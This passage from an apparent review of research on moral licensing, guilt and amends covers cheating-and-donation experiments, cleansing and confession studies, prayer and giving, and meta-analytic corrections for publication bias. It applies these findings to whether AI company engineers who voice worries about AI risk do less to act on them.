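| Reported three fives before the 80th roll | 50% | 62% |
| Estimated share who cheated | 31.7% | 49.7% |
| Average gift from a $10 prize | $4.06 | $2.13 |
| Average gift from a $25 prize | $8.07 | $5.03 |

Cojoc and Stoian could estimate how many students had cheated, but not which ones. An honest student has about a 31% chance of rolling three fives in at least one of 80 attempts, so many of the reported successes must have been false.

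The evidence that advance knowledge increased cheating is only suggestive. Most of Cojoc and Stoian's tests gave p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, and some of those were one-sided, meaning they tested for a difference only in the expected direction. With about 65 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.49 or larger. A separate team found the same pattern with a different temptation, which makes it more believable, although neither experiment directly replicated the other.

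The statistical evidence for the difference in giving is much stronger (p = .001 for the smaller prize and p = .003 for the larger), and it counts against the story about Omar. If students had cheated because they planned to make up for it, the group that knew about the donation should have given more, but it gave less. Its average donation across both prizes was also lower ($3.48 against $4.82), although more of its members won the larger prize. Fading guilt can't explain this, because students who falsely reported three fives moved straight on to the donation, when cheaters should be most generous according to conscience accounting.

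Cojoc and Stoian explained the low donations by what they called conscience numbing, and they set it against the older idea that guilt leads to good deeds. They wrote a person's guilt as

G = θc + g(θc, s).

Here c is 1 if the person cheated and 0 if not, θ is how much she minds breaking social norms, and s is how far her donation falls short of what she thinks she should give. The first term is guilt about cheating, and the second is guilt about stinginess. If guilt prompts amends, having cheated should make each dollar she withholds feel worse, so cheaters should give more than honest people. They should give less if cheating numbs the conscience, because each withheld dollar would then feel less bad. Students who reported three fives suspiciously early gave about $1.77 less of the $10 prize than other students, which fits numbing.

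There are two reasons to doubt that the result proves numbing. First, in this formula a donation can spare a cheater some guilt about stinginess but can never reduce θc, the guilt about the cheating itself, so Cojoc and Stoian's model of amends leaves out Omar's reason for donating. Second, students who never reported three fives, and so had certainly not lied, also gave less if they had known about the donation from the start, even though they had no cheating to numb them. Cojoc and Stoian suggested that these students had treated their honesty as a licence to give less, and that this kind of licensing works only when people make both decisions together. A more mundane explanation is that the request surprised the other group, while people with advance warning had time to settle on a small gift. Advance warning would then lower donations from honest and dishonest students alike.

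Even if the donations remain hard to explain, more cheating and less giving together show how a plan to make amends could do harm. The plan can make wrongdoing feel acceptable whether or not the person carries it out. An engineer might accept a project she thinks is reckless because she means to give her bonus to safety research, or to resign after one more product release. If she then does neither, the plan has still helped her accept the project. She only has to believe privately that she will put things right later, and she doesn't have to express concern to anyone.

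### Considering a forbidden trade

People may try to restore their sense of being moral even when they have done nothing wrong. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied what they called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value, such as a child's life, against money. They predicted that merely considering such a trade would make people feel contaminated and lead them to reaffirm the value.

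In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited students from political groups, 90 of whom fitted clearly into one of four camps. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and forbidden ones, such as votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. They also said how willing they were to volunteer for a campaign against a proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half answered this question before seeing the list of purchases and half afterwards. Seeing the list first raised willingness among liberals from 4.35 to 5.68 on a seven-point scale, and among conservatives from 4.48 to 5.46. It made almost no difference to libertarians, who didn't mind such sales, or to Marxists, who disliked many ordinary purchases as well. The effect across all the students together was not significant. The researchers had predicted that the effect would depend on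 ideology, but each camp was small, with only 34 liberals and 30 conservatives divided between the two orders.

In the second experiment, 228 people read a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, he had to choose between paying $1 million for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant and spending the money on other hospital needs. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. Readers of the money version were more willing to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation (4.88 against 4.06). Among these readers, willingness was higher when Robert agonized over the decision (5.33) than when he decided quickly (4.46).

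Tetlock and colleagues also suggested that the materials may have produced these results by alerting people to a real problem. Someone who has just read about a market in orphans may think the campaign against it needs more help, without feeling contaminated. This explanation fits the first experiment well. It fits the second less well, because both versions of the story mentioned a shortage of organ donors, and the shortage was no worse when Robert took longer to decide. But the second experiment had no neutral story, so it is unclear whether the choice about money raised people's willingness to volunteer or the choice between two boys lowered it.

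Tetlock and colleagues reported similar behavior in later experiments in the same paper. People committed to racial equality tried to reaffirm their fairness after unwittingly using statistics tied to race, and Christian fundamentalists engaged in moral cleansing after considering alternative versions of Bible stories. These experiments extend the idea to other sacred values, but they come from the same team and are not direct replications. Also, in the two experiments on taboo trade-offs, participants only said how willing they were to volunteer and did not have to do any volunteer work.

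Tetlock and colleagues considered whether one response to a taboo trade-off, such as voicing outrage, would leave people feeling no need to do anything else, or whether people would add further responses. Among students who answered the volunteering question after judging the list, the more outraged ones were also more willing to volunteer (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match). Students also did not condemn the forbidden trades any less when they had first had a chance to offer their help. The correlation can't rule out substitution, because people who care more tend to do more of everything, and an outraged student might have been even more willing to volunteer if she had not vented first.

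## Whether expressing guilt reduces later amends

If guilt drives people to make amends, anything that relieves guilt without repairing the harm should reduce amends. This could happen without moral licensing. If admitting that her work is dangerous makes an engineer feel less guilty, she has less reason to change what she does, even if she takes no pride in the admission.

The example of Leila, who lied to a stranger for money, shows how much relief this would take. She would pay $12 to stop feeling bad, and a $4 donation would remove half of whatever guilt she still has. Suppose she tells a friend about the lie just before the collector arrives. If telling him removes a quarter of her guilt, the donation would still buy her $4.50 of relief, so she gives. If it removes half, the donation would buy only $3 of relief, so she keeps her money. In general, if talking removes a fraction k of her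 guilt G, she donates when

r × (1 − k) × G > x,

where x is the cost of the donation and r is the fraction of her remaining guilt that it removes. Leila stops giving once k reaches one third. A woman with twice as much guilt would keep giving until k reached two thirds, and a woman with half as much would never have given. Talking therefore replaces amends only for people who feel guilty enough to act, but not so guilty that they would act anyway.

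The formula assumes that talking only relieves guilt. But talking could also keep the lie on Leila's mind when her guilt would otherwise have faded, or lead her friend to ask what she is going to do about it. So researchers have to measure what people do after expressing guilt, as well as whether they feel better.

### Washing after wrongdoing

Zhong and Liljenquist published the best-known test in 2006. Students wrote about something unethical they had done, and some then cleaned their hands with an antiseptic wipe. The researchers then asked all the students to volunteer to help a graduate student. According to National Geographic's *The Lady Macbeth effect*, 74% of those who had not used a wipe agreed, compared with 41% of those who had. Zhong and Liljenquist suggested that the wipes had "washed away their moral stains". Hitti pointed out in a CBS News report that the study did not show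 why students agreed or refused.

Because every student had recalled a misdeed, nobody knows whether a wipe would also have reduced volunteering among students who had recalled something neutral. Lee and Schwarz (2021) suggest in *Grounded procedures* that it might, because they argue that washing separates people from whatever has just happened to them, good or bad. In one experiment they describe, gamblers bet less on a losing streak and more on a winning streak, but washing their hands removed both tendencies. If washing weakens the influence of recent luck as well as recent guilt, its effect is weak evidence about the effect of talking, which keeps a person's attention on what she did.

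The students had all already expressed something like guilt by writing about their misdeeds. About three quarters of those who then did nothing else still volunteered. No group recalled a misdeed without writing it down, so we can't tell whether the writing made students more or less helpful.

The effect sizes that Lee and Schwarz list raise another doubt about whether people volunteered less only because they felt less guilty. Using a wipe reduced volunteering by d = 0.777 but reduced the unpleasant feelings that follow wrongdoing by only d = 0.443. If reduced guilt were the whole explanation, the effect on volunteering should be no larger than the effect on guilt. However, the difference could be due to chance or to a crude measure of feelings.

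Three other teams have tested whether washing reduces helping. Gámez, Díaz and Marrero repeated the experiment in Spain in 2011, and Lee and Schwarz put the effect on helping at 0.716, almost as large as the original. The *Washing Away Your Sins* page in FORRT's database of replications nevertheless lists their paper as a failed replication. The Spanish samples were small, so even an effect this large could easily have been non-significant, and the paper also reported near-zero effects on other outcomes.

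In 2009, Fayard, Bassi and colleagues used a larger sample but changed the design, varying whether the wipe was scented and whether people rubbed their hands. The effect size for helping was 0.230. If 74% of people volunteer without washing, an effect of that size would reduce the figure to about 65%. A study would need roughly 300 people per group to detect it reliably.

Reuven, Liberman and Dar reported in 2013 that cleaning relieved moral emotions and reduced willingness to help in a study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The effect may be stronger in this group, some of whom wash compulsively, than in other people. All these results are in the same direction, but the effect in Fayard and her co-authors' larger sample was less than a third the size of the original.

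### Wanting to wash

Most replications have tested the reverse claim, that wrongdoing makes people want to wash. Psychologists call this the Macbeth effect, after Lady Macbeth's attempt to scrub imaginary blood from her hands. *Replication failure* (Gilmore, 2023) describes one of Zhong and Liljenquist's experiments, in which 27 students copied out a first-person story about a lawyer who finds a document that a rival needs. The lawyer either leaves it on the rival's desk or takes it to the shredder. Students who copied the dishonest version rated soap, toothpaste and other cleaning products as more desirable than the other students did, but not batteries or chocolate bars.

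Earp, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *Out, Damned Spot*, repeated this experiment with 153 students in Britain and online samples of 156 Americans and 286 Indians, and found no effect in any group. The students in Britain gave the cleaning products an average rating of 3.09 after the honest story and 3.08 after the dishonest one. Siev, Zuckerman and Siev (2018), in *The Relationship Between Immorality And Cleansing*, pooled 15 studies of the desire to wash and found an average effect of 0.17. In studies from independent laboratories, the average was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.19, so any general effect is probably very small.

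These failures don't show that washing has no effect on helping. A person may not particularly want to shower after telling a lie and still feel better after showering. FORRT lists five replications of the 2006 paper, four of which failed, but two of those four tested only the desire to wash. The one that succeeded, by Reuven and colleagues, tested helping. According to the British Psychological Society, Siev and colleagues also thought the evidence that washing relieves moral discomfort was stronger than the evidence that discomfort makes people want to wash.

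Researchers agree less about the wider evidence. *Wipe it off* (2024) pools 230 experiments on physical cleansing, with 42,793 participants, and finds an average effect of 0.315. Eight methods of correcting for publication bias gave estimates between 0.103 and 0.331. The average covers everything from the desire to wash to feelings of guilt, in moral and non-moral settings, so it doesn't measure how much washing reduces amends.

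Lee and Schwarz had earlier defended cleansing effects partly by pointing to nine successful replications alongside eight unsuccessful ones. But publication bias can distort such a count. In a reply, Ross, van Aert and colleagues (2021) argued that publication bias and flexible analysis had also inflated the pooled estimates. They added that preregistered replications, in which researchers fix their methods and analysis in advance, had found no evidence of cleansing effects.

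### Confession

Confession is closer than washing to what AI staff do, because the person has to put the wrong into words. It also seems to bring relief. *Does Certainty of Divine Forgiveness Predict the Distinct Psychological Effects*, a Wake Forest University thesis, recruited 89 Catholics and had them spend a week each on confession, private prayer and a control activity, in varying order. They reported less shame and guilt after confession or prayer than after the control activity. Confession was more unpleasant at the time but did not bring more relief than private prayer. The thesis does not report whether people gave or helped more afterwards.

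In *The Effects of Confession on Altruism* (1975), Harris, Benson and Hall asked Catholics for a charitable donation either before or after confession. People were more generous before it, as we would expect if expressing guilt reduces later amends. Because the study took place at a church, the guilt and relief were presumably real.

Everyone in this comparison had chosen to confess, so the gap can't reflect a difference between Catholics who confess and those who don't. But people on their way out differ from people on their way in by more than their guilt. They may be in a hurry to leave, or want to say the prayers the priest set as penance. If they see those prayers as their amends, the penance could reduce giving even if admitting the sin did not.

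McKay and colleagues found that thinking about confession increased donations rather than reducing them. They recruited 36 Catholics, gave each of them £5 in coins, and asked them to privately recall a sin. The "absolved" group then remembered confessing that sin, or imagined confessing it if they never had, before getting a chance to donate to a local Catholic church. The control group got that chance before thinking about confession. The absolved group gave significantly more (p = .002), and the effect was stronger among people who believed in divine judgment or took part in more religious activities.

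An important difference between the two studies is who received the money. In McKay and his colleagues' study, it went to the church, which had granted forgiveness. A grateful person might give more to her own church after absolution and less to anyone else, so both findings could be correct. McKay and his colleagues concluded only that confession promotes commitment to the church, and they called for research on whether it also increases generosity towards outsiders. If something similar happens at work, an engineer who confides her worries to sympathetic colleagues could become more loyal to the company, which is not the kind of amends critics want from her.

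McKay and his colleagues assigned people to groups at random, but had only 33 participants after excluding three who were suspicious about the donation. Their statistics imply an effect of about d = 1.2. The true effect is probably smaller, because with so few people only an effect above about 0.7 could have reached significance. It is also unclear whether remembering a confession relieved anyone's guilt. The researchers asked one group about their feelings before the donation and the other group after it, so they could not compare the answers. They suggested that recalling a confession might even have increased guilt by drawing attention to the sin, or that thinking about religion might have made people more generous.

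Some forms of absolution require people to make amends. McKay and colleagues describe the Pomio Kivung, a religious movement among subsistence farmers in Papua New Guinea, whose followers paid fines to be absolved. Despite their poverty, they raised thousands of dollars this way and spent the money on public services. They also donated to victims of natural disasters abroad. People who sign an open letter usually don't have to pay anything, so signing can relieve their guilt without any amends.

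### Prayer and sympathy

After disasters and mass shootings in the United States, critics often say that politicians offer "thoughts and prayers" instead of doing anything. Thunström (2020), in *Thoughts and Prayers*, tested whether such gestures reduce donations. In the main experiment, 401 Americans read about the victims of Hurricane Harvey and received $5, which they could keep or donate to the Red Cross. Thunström first asked some of the Christians to pray for the victims and others to think about them. A control group went straight to the donation decision. The atheists and agnostics were either in the control group or asked to think about the victims.

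Christians in the prayer group gave less than Christians in the control group. Thinking about the victims made no significant difference. Two follow-up experiments tested prayer again after Hurricane Florence. In the second, participants chose between giving 50 cents and giving nothing.

| | Harvey, up to $5 | Florence, up to $5 | Florence, 50 cents or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians compared | 163 | 170 | 188 |
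| Gave without a request to pray | $1.98 on average | $2.06 on average | 46% of people |
| Gave after a request to pray | $1.23 on average | $1.51 on average | 52% of people |
| p, allowing for a difference in either direction | .024 | about .09 | .39 |

Thunström counted the first follow-up as a successful replication, based on a one-sided test (p = .046). The second follow-up showed no reduction. A rough average of the three effects, weighted by sample size, is a reduction of d = 0.15, with a confidence interval from an increase of 0.02 to a reduction of 0.32. Thunström suggested that 50 cents may have been too little for people to care about, or that praying may make people more willing to take a further step when it costs little. Either explanation could be true, but only the main experiment was registered in advance.

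Donnelly and colleagues later repeated the prayer study as part of their audit, comparing Christians who prayed with Christians who only thought about the victims. They don't list it among the repeats that showed licensing or consistency, which implies that they found no significant difference. They aimed for samples two and a half times as large as the originals, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the null result. The original finding may have been a false positive.

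Even if the finding is sound, it isn't evidence about guilt. Nobody in the experiment had caused the hurricane, and Thunström's explanation is that people who pray believe they have already helped. In a separate survey, 67% of Christians said that praying for someone feels like helping, while only 27% of all respondents said the same of thinking about someone. Thunström expressed this in a formula for how satisfied a donor is with her choice:

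U = e − d + g(d) + αv(βr + d).

Here e is the money she starts with, d is her donation, and g(d) is the pleasure of giving. The last term is her concern for the victims, where r is the prayer, β is how much good she thinks the prayer does, v is how well off she thinks her prayer and money leave the victims, and α is how much she cares about them. Each extra bit of help adds less to v than the one before, so if she thinks her prayer has already helped, another dollar seems less valuable and she gives less. But praying may also increase her sympathy, α, and lead her to give more. Whether she gives more or less overall depends on which effect is stronger.

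For someone who only thinks about the victims, β is zero, so the gesture can't make a donation seem less necessary. For AI staff, this implies something different from the usual charge. An engineer who signs a warning because she believes it will change government policy might then feel less need to resign. Another who complains about the danger to a friend, expecting nothing to come of it, would have no reason to feel that way. The gesture would be most likely to replace action when the person is sincere and optimistic about it. If she is right that it is useful, the replacement may not be bad.

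### Admitting only part of the wrong

Public statements about AI risk are usually far from full confessions. An engineer may say that the industry is moving too fast without mentioning that she designed the system she is worried about. Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi studied partial confessions like this in *I Cheated, but Only a Little* (2014). In their experiments, people could earn more money by lying about how well they had predicted coin tosses, and later had a chance to confess. Many cheaters admitted to only some of their cheating. They expected a partial confession to be more believable than a denial, and it was. But they ended up feeling worse than people who confessed everything or nothing.

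If this applies to AI staff, a half-admission may not relieve guilt at all, so it couldn't replace amends in the way the hypothesis describes. It might even increase the pressure to act. However, participants chose how much to confess, so those who confessed partially may have been more troubled to begin with. The researchers also measured feelings rather than amends. Someone who feels bad after a half-confession might confess the rest or avoid the subject from then on.

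An engineer who publicly warns about AI may not feel that she is confessing. If she thinks her company makes AI safer, she can sincerely give the warning without feeling guilty about her own part in the technology. The warning would then not relieve any guilt, so it would not affect her later amends in that way.

### How well the claim holds up

The claim that expressing guilt reduces amends is plausible but weakly supported. The best evidence for it is the study by Harris et al., because it involved real confession followed by a real request for money, but the result from McKay et al. suggests the opposite. On balance, the washing studies suggest that washing reduces helping, but the participants were not expressing anything by washing. None of these researchers randomly chose which guilty people could put their guilt into words.

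The repeated failures to find moral licensing are not evidence against the claim that expressing guilt reduces later amends, nor would stronger evidence for licensing support it, because a person can lose the urge to make amends without believing she has done anything good. Even if Thunström's experiments on prayer had replicated well, they would be evidence about good deeds rather than expressions of guilt, because the participants had done nothing to feel guilty about and most Christians regard prayer as a way of helping.

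The amends in all these experiments were also small. Volunteers gave up a little time, and donors gave up at most £5 or $5. Resigning is a much larger sacrifice, so expressing guilt could change that decision only for someone like Ines, who was already close to leaving.

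## What replication audits and meta-analyses found

Few experiments on licensing and amends are large enough to be conclusive on their own. A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Averaging partly cancels out chance errors. The first two meta-analyses of moral licensing put the average effect slightly above 0.3. Later reviewers found smaller effects, mainly because they adjusted for missing studies and included experiments the first reviewers had left out.

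### The early estimates

Blanken and colleagues based their 2015 average of 0.31 on 7,397 participants, or about 81 per comparison. The confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.38 made licensing look well established, but the results varied more than chance would explain, and the reviewers could not find out why. The effect was about the same size for real and hypothetical behavior, and within and across domains. Only journal publication made a detectable difference.

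Publication bias may not fully explain that difference between published and unpublished work. Of the 34 unpublished comparisons, 20 came from the reviewers' own laboratory, so the low unpublished average may partly reflect how one team ran its experiments. But the published studies alone also showed signs of bias. The smaller ones reported larger effects, and a standard method for estimating missing studies from the asymmetry of a funnel plot suggested that 21 were missing.

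The rules for choosing studies also favored licensing. When researchers had predicted licensing in one condition and not in another, Blanken and colleagues usually kept only the first. Conway and Peetz, for example, asked people to recall a recent or a distant good deed and expected only the recent one to lead to licensing, so the meta-analysis leaves out the distant-deed condition. This makes sense if researchers know in advance when licensing will occur. But if some of them settled on their predictions after seeing the data, the rule excludes conditions because licensing didn't appear in them.

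Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, pooled 106 effects and got an overall estimate of 0.32. They expected licensing to be stronger where people treat morality as central to who they are. As one indicator of that, they cited a survey in which 13% of Germans, 40% of Americans and 57% of Thais said religion was important in their lives. According to Ferguson and colleagues, they found licensing in North American and Western European samples but the opposite, positive consistency, in Southeast Asian ones, although the survey figures would have suggested strong licensing in Thailand.

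Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reexamined the data behind the Southeast Asian result and found that Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had counted several outcomes from the same people as separate studies. Only one independent sample remained, with an effect of −0.37 and a confidence interval that just reached zero.

Kuper and Bott also found that Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered Mazar and Zhong's cheating result twice, as 3.2 and 3.5, when the correct effect was about 0.53. Mazar and Zhong had mislabeled their standard errors as standard deviations. With 40 people in a group, the standard error of an average is about a sixth of the standard deviation, so dividing by the wrong one makes an effect look about six times too large. The mistake accounted for much of the apparent finding that licensing is stronger when the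 control group recalls something bad. After correcting such errors and merging results that shared participants, Kuper and Bott had 76 effects with an average of 0.27.

### How many missing studies it would take

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch argued that publication bias could not explain their result. They calculated that it would take 4,531 unpublished studies with null results to make the average effect non-significant, which is implausibly many.

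Kuper and Bott rejected the calculation because it assumes that the missing studies have an average effect of zero. Suppose licensing doesn't exist and ten teams test it. By chance, their results scatter evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and journals publish only the three highest. The ten results average zero, so the seven unpublished ones must average less than zero. Including them would lower the published average more than the calculation assumes, and far fewer missing studies would be needed to erase the effect.

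### Reading off the effect at zero error

Kuper and Bott instead estimated what the average would have been without selective publication. They first used a regression to fit a line relating the studies' results to their standard errors. A study's standard error is its typical error, the roughly √(2/n) used earlier to work out sample sizes. If researchers published everything, small studies would underestimate the effect as often as they overestimated it, and the line would be flat.

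Selective publication tilts the line, because a small study can reach significance only with a large effect. Three invented studies show the pattern.

| People per group | Standard error | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Between the first study and the last, the standard error falls by 0.25 and the effect falls by 0.50, so the slope is 2. The middle study lies on the same line:

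effect = −0.05 + 2 × standard error.

A study with unlimited participants would have a standard error of zero and would measure the true effect exactly, leaving no lucky or unlucky results for journals to choose between. The corrected estimate is therefore the height of the line at zero standard error, which is −0.05. The plain mean of the three effects is 0.38. Weighting each study by its precision (one divided by the square of its standard error) lowers the mean to 0.22, still well above the corrected estimate.

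In the real data, Kuper and Bott found a slope of 1.36 (p = .008) and a corrected effect of −0.05, the same as in the invented example. The confidence interval for the corrected effect ran from −0.26 to 0.16. On their fitted line, a study with 16 people per group would report an effect of about 0.43 and one with 200 per group about 0.09, even though the estimated true effect is roughly zero.

Their second method, a selection model, uses the numbers of significant and non-significant results. Suppose a literature contains 40 significant results and 20 non-significant ones. If the true effect is so small that two thirds of the studies should miss significance, 40 significant results imply 80 non-significant ones, so 60 are missing. The model estimates three quantities: the average effect, how much the true effect varies between studies, and the chance that a non-significant study appears relative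 to a significant one. It does this by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. For licensing, the estimated average effect was 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

### When the corrections mislead

Of the two corrected estimates, 0.18 would be a weak but real effect, while −0.05 would mean no licensing. Their intervals overlap, though, and any true effect between 0.06 and 0.16 is compatible with both.

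Kuper and Bott had reason to think that 0.18 was too high. The selection model assumes that results become easier to publish once p falls below .05, but several researchers in this literature had treated p-values between .05 and .10 as partial support for licensing or had used one-sided tests. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold to allow for this, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower. This result is only suggestive, because they tried the new threshold after seeing that their two methods disagreed.

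Their other reason was that many experiments measured several outcomes. A team might publish because one outcome was significant, while the meta-analysis uses the average of them all. This makes the selection harder to detect with the model. In the most extreme case in Kuper and Bott's simulations, the corrected estimate could be more than 0.10 too high.

The regression can err in the other direction, by correcting for publication bias that isn't there. In the invented example, suppose the smallest study sent people to work in a food bank for an afternoon, while the largest asked online participants to remember doing someone a favor. The food bank work might have the stronger effect. The regression would still return −0.05, even if every study had been published. Researchers who expect a strong effect may sensibly recruit fewer people, which produces the same slope as publication bias.

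Kuper and Bott thought this unlikely for licensing, because nobody had worked out what makes the effect strong or weak. The slope also remained after they allowed for culture and type of control group. More persuasively, the effects shrank when other teams repeated small experiments with many more people and the same or nearly the same tasks, which a difference between food banks and online surveys can't explain.

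The estimate also depends on the shape of the line. A straight line tends to correct too much when there is a real effect, so analysts replace the standard error with its square if the first estimate is significantly different from zero. With the usual weights, this changes the estimate for the three invented studies from −0.05 to 0.11. Both estimates are guesses, because they extrapolate to a standard error of zero and even the largest study had a standard error of 0.10.

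Simulations by Carter and co-workers show that the regression can overestimate or underestimate the effect when true effects vary a lot between studies. But it worked well in at least one notable case, ego depletion (the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it). A meta-analysis of almost 200 studies had found an effect of 0.62, which the regression reduced to about zero. Two large replication projects later found no effect.

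For licensing, the correction methods differ most in their estimates for North America. The uncorrected average effect was 0.38 there and 0.21 in Europe. The selection model gives 0.31 for North America and 0.11 for Europe, while the regression gives −0.13 and 0.10. North Americans therefore appear much more prone to licensing than Europeans under the selection model, but less prone under the regression. Kuper and Bott considered the regional difference worth further study, but it is too uncertain to support conclusions about AI companies in California.

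### Doing wrong and failing to do good

Ferguson and colleagues addressed selective evidence differently, by including any experiment with the right design, whatever result its authors had expected. This brought in foot-in-the-door studies, in which people who agree to a small request, such as wearing a charity's badge, later face a larger one. Like licensing experiments, these studies test how a good deed affects the next decision, but earlier reviewers had left them out because their authors predict consistency rather than licensing.

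Across 217 effects and 31,242 participants, the average effect was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Ferguson and colleagues attached little importance to this average because opposite effects could cancel out. Much of the variation came from whether the second act was good or bad and whether the experiment belonged to the foot-in-the-door tradition.

| Second choice | Effects | Average result after a good first act |
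|---|---|---|
| Whether to do something wrong, such as cheat | 67 | Licensing, 0.25 |
| Whether to do a good deed, outside foot-in-the-door studies | 109 | Almost no effect, 0.03 towards licensing |
| Whether to do a good deed, in foot-in-the-door studies | 37 | Consistency, 0.44 |

A second statistical model gave 0.24 for the first row, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.33. People who had done, recalled or imagined something good were somewhat more willing to do wrong, but no less willing to donate or help. Once Ferguson and colleagues accounted for the overlap between features, licensing no longer appeared to need an imagined good deed or a change of domain.

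Whether this evidence supports the charge against AI staff depends largely on which row the engineer belongs in. If continuing to build a dangerous system is wrong, as a critic would say, the first row gives some support to the idea that a public warning makes it easier to continue. But if resigning is a sacrifice beyond what duty requires, staying is a good deed left undone, and the second row gives that idea no support. The experiments can't settle which row applies, because that is a moral question about her job.

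Even in laboratory studies, it is hard to distinguish doing more harm from doing less good. Blanken and colleagues tried, but left the distinction out of their main analysis because both of their coders found it problematic. The coders couldn't decide, for instance, whether preferring a White applicant to a Black one was more of something bad or less of something good. Ferguson's coders agreed almost perfectly (0.98, where 1 is complete agreement). This shows that they applied the same rule, but a different rule could have given a different result.

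The difference between the results for good deeds and for wrongs was also unexpected. Ferguson and colleagues had separated the two as a rough measure of ambiguity, since people find it easier to excuse failing to help than doing harm. On that reading, the credentials account predicts licensing when the second act is a good deed in the same domain, but they found consistency of 0.16. The credits account, which makes an exception for hypocrisy, predicts no licensing when the second act is a wrong in the same domain, but they found licensing of 0.25.

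One objection is that the measure misclassifies some of the best-known experiments. Monin and Miller designed the question about the cement company to have an innocent explanation, yet the measure classes it as a blatant wrong. Ferguson and colleagues therefore re-sorted the studies by whether participants had a plausible excuse. The averages for both accounts were then close to zero. Only five effects met the conditions for hypocrisy, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.41, so that part of the test could hardly distinguish the theories.

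Ferguson and colleagues speculated that temptation may explain the pattern better. Cheating brings a reward, while refusing to help only saves money or effort, so someone tempted to cheat has more reason to look for an excuse and may find one in a recent good deed. They had not preregistered their analysis, and the result contradicted the predictions behind the analysis, so it needs to be tested on new data.

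### Making up for a wrong

Ferguson and colleagues also pooled 132 effects of a bad first act, from 14,443 people. Participants then did more good than the control group, with an average effect of 0.27 (interval 0.18 to 0.37). They showed no sign of doing less harm (−0.02), although that estimate is based on only 18 effects and has a wide interval (−0.28 to 0.24). If the difference between these two results is real, an engineer who feels guilty about her work might be more likely to give to charity but no more likely to stop the work.

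Some of the bad acts were mild. In some studies, experimenters asked for a large favor, waited for people to refuse, then asked for a smaller one, and Ferguson and colleagues counted the refusal as a failure to help. People may agree to the second request because the experimenter seems to have compromised and they feel they should too, which has little to do with guilt. But the effect was about as large (0.25) in the 64 comparisons where people had actively done, recalled or imagined something wrong. The credits account predicts that worse acts prompt more amends, and there was no sign of that.

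The compensation effect was 0.30 when people described what they would do and 0.16 when they actually did something or agreed to a real request. This difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, the smaller figure is more relevant to costly action.

Ferguson and colleagues checked their results with the same two corrections that Kuper and Bott had used.

| Evidence | Uncorrected | Regression | Selection model |
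|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, all studies (Kuper and Bott) | 0.27 | −0.05 | 0.18 |
| Licensing, second act a wrong (Ferguson and colleagues) | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.004 |
| Compensation, second act a good deed (Ferguson and colleagues) | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

The one kind of licensing that had looked reliable therefore disappeared after correction by either method. Ferguson and colleagues advised against taking the corrected figures as the true effects, because both methods can overcorrect when studies are small and varied, as these were. They recommended treating the uncorrected averages as upper limits. For wrongs after a good deed, the true effect could be anything from zero to about 0.25, a range that includes the 0.15 from *Many Labs 3*.

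Compensation, in which wrongdoing prompts amends, holds up somewhat better under the selection model. The evidence for it still calls for caution because it comes almost entirely from studies that journals chose to publish. Only 5 of the 132 compensation effects came from unpublished work, compared with 58 of the 217 effects of a good first act.

The foot-in-the-door result held up under both checks. The regression showed no sign of bias, and the selection model raised the estimate of consistency from 0.44 to 0.47. But Ferguson and colleagues knew of no large replications in that literature and had no unpublished studies from it.

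They also pointed out that foot-in-the-door researchers may have left licensing results unpublished before 2001, and that some licensing researchers may have left consistency results unpublished since then. Every study in their collection from before 2001 came from foot-in-the-door research, where a drop in helping after a first good deed looked like a failed experiment. Monin and Miller's paper then gave that result a name and made it publishable.

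### Repeating a random sample

Statistical corrections can only estimate what is missing. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting new data, and they randomly selected the papers to replicate. Researchers who choose which studies to repeat tend to pick famous or doubtful ones, so a string of failures may be weak evidence about the rest of the field.

The team began with 224 articles that two earlier reviews had covered or that had cited Blanken's meta-analysis. Pairs of readers kept the experiments that tried to induce licensing and could be run online, which left about 110 studies from 53 papers. The team put the papers in random order and assigned them to 22 doctoral students. If a paper contained several suitable studies, the choice among them was also random. The team skipped some for practical reasons, such as missing detail about the method. Each student registered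 the method and analysis in advance and recruited 2.5 times as many people as the original study. A second student tested the survey and checked the analysis.

In some of the original papers, researchers had predicted licensing in one condition and no effect, or consistency, in another. Donnelly and colleagues counted these as separate findings, for a total of 25.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
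|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| Neither | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. If licensing and consistency did not exist, 25 tests at the usual threshold would produce, on average, fewer than one false positive in each direction. Chance could therefore easily account for the one clear case of licensing, but five cases of consistency are many more than it would usually produce. The audit therefore provides better evidence that good deeds encourage further good deeds than that they excuse bad ones.

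Effects were smaller than the originals in 80% of the 25 replications and went in the same direction in 64%, or 16 of them. If both directions were equally likely, 16 or more would match the originals about 11% of the time.

Both findings that showed licensing involved wrongs. In one, people who had earned money through a platform with a social purpose declared less of their income. The other concerned willingness to commit immoral acts. All five cases of consistency involved charity or the environment. This loosely fits the division Ferguson and colleagues found, but two findings are too few to show much of a pattern. The audit also included experiments on racial bias in hiring, also a wrong, and none of those is among the successes.

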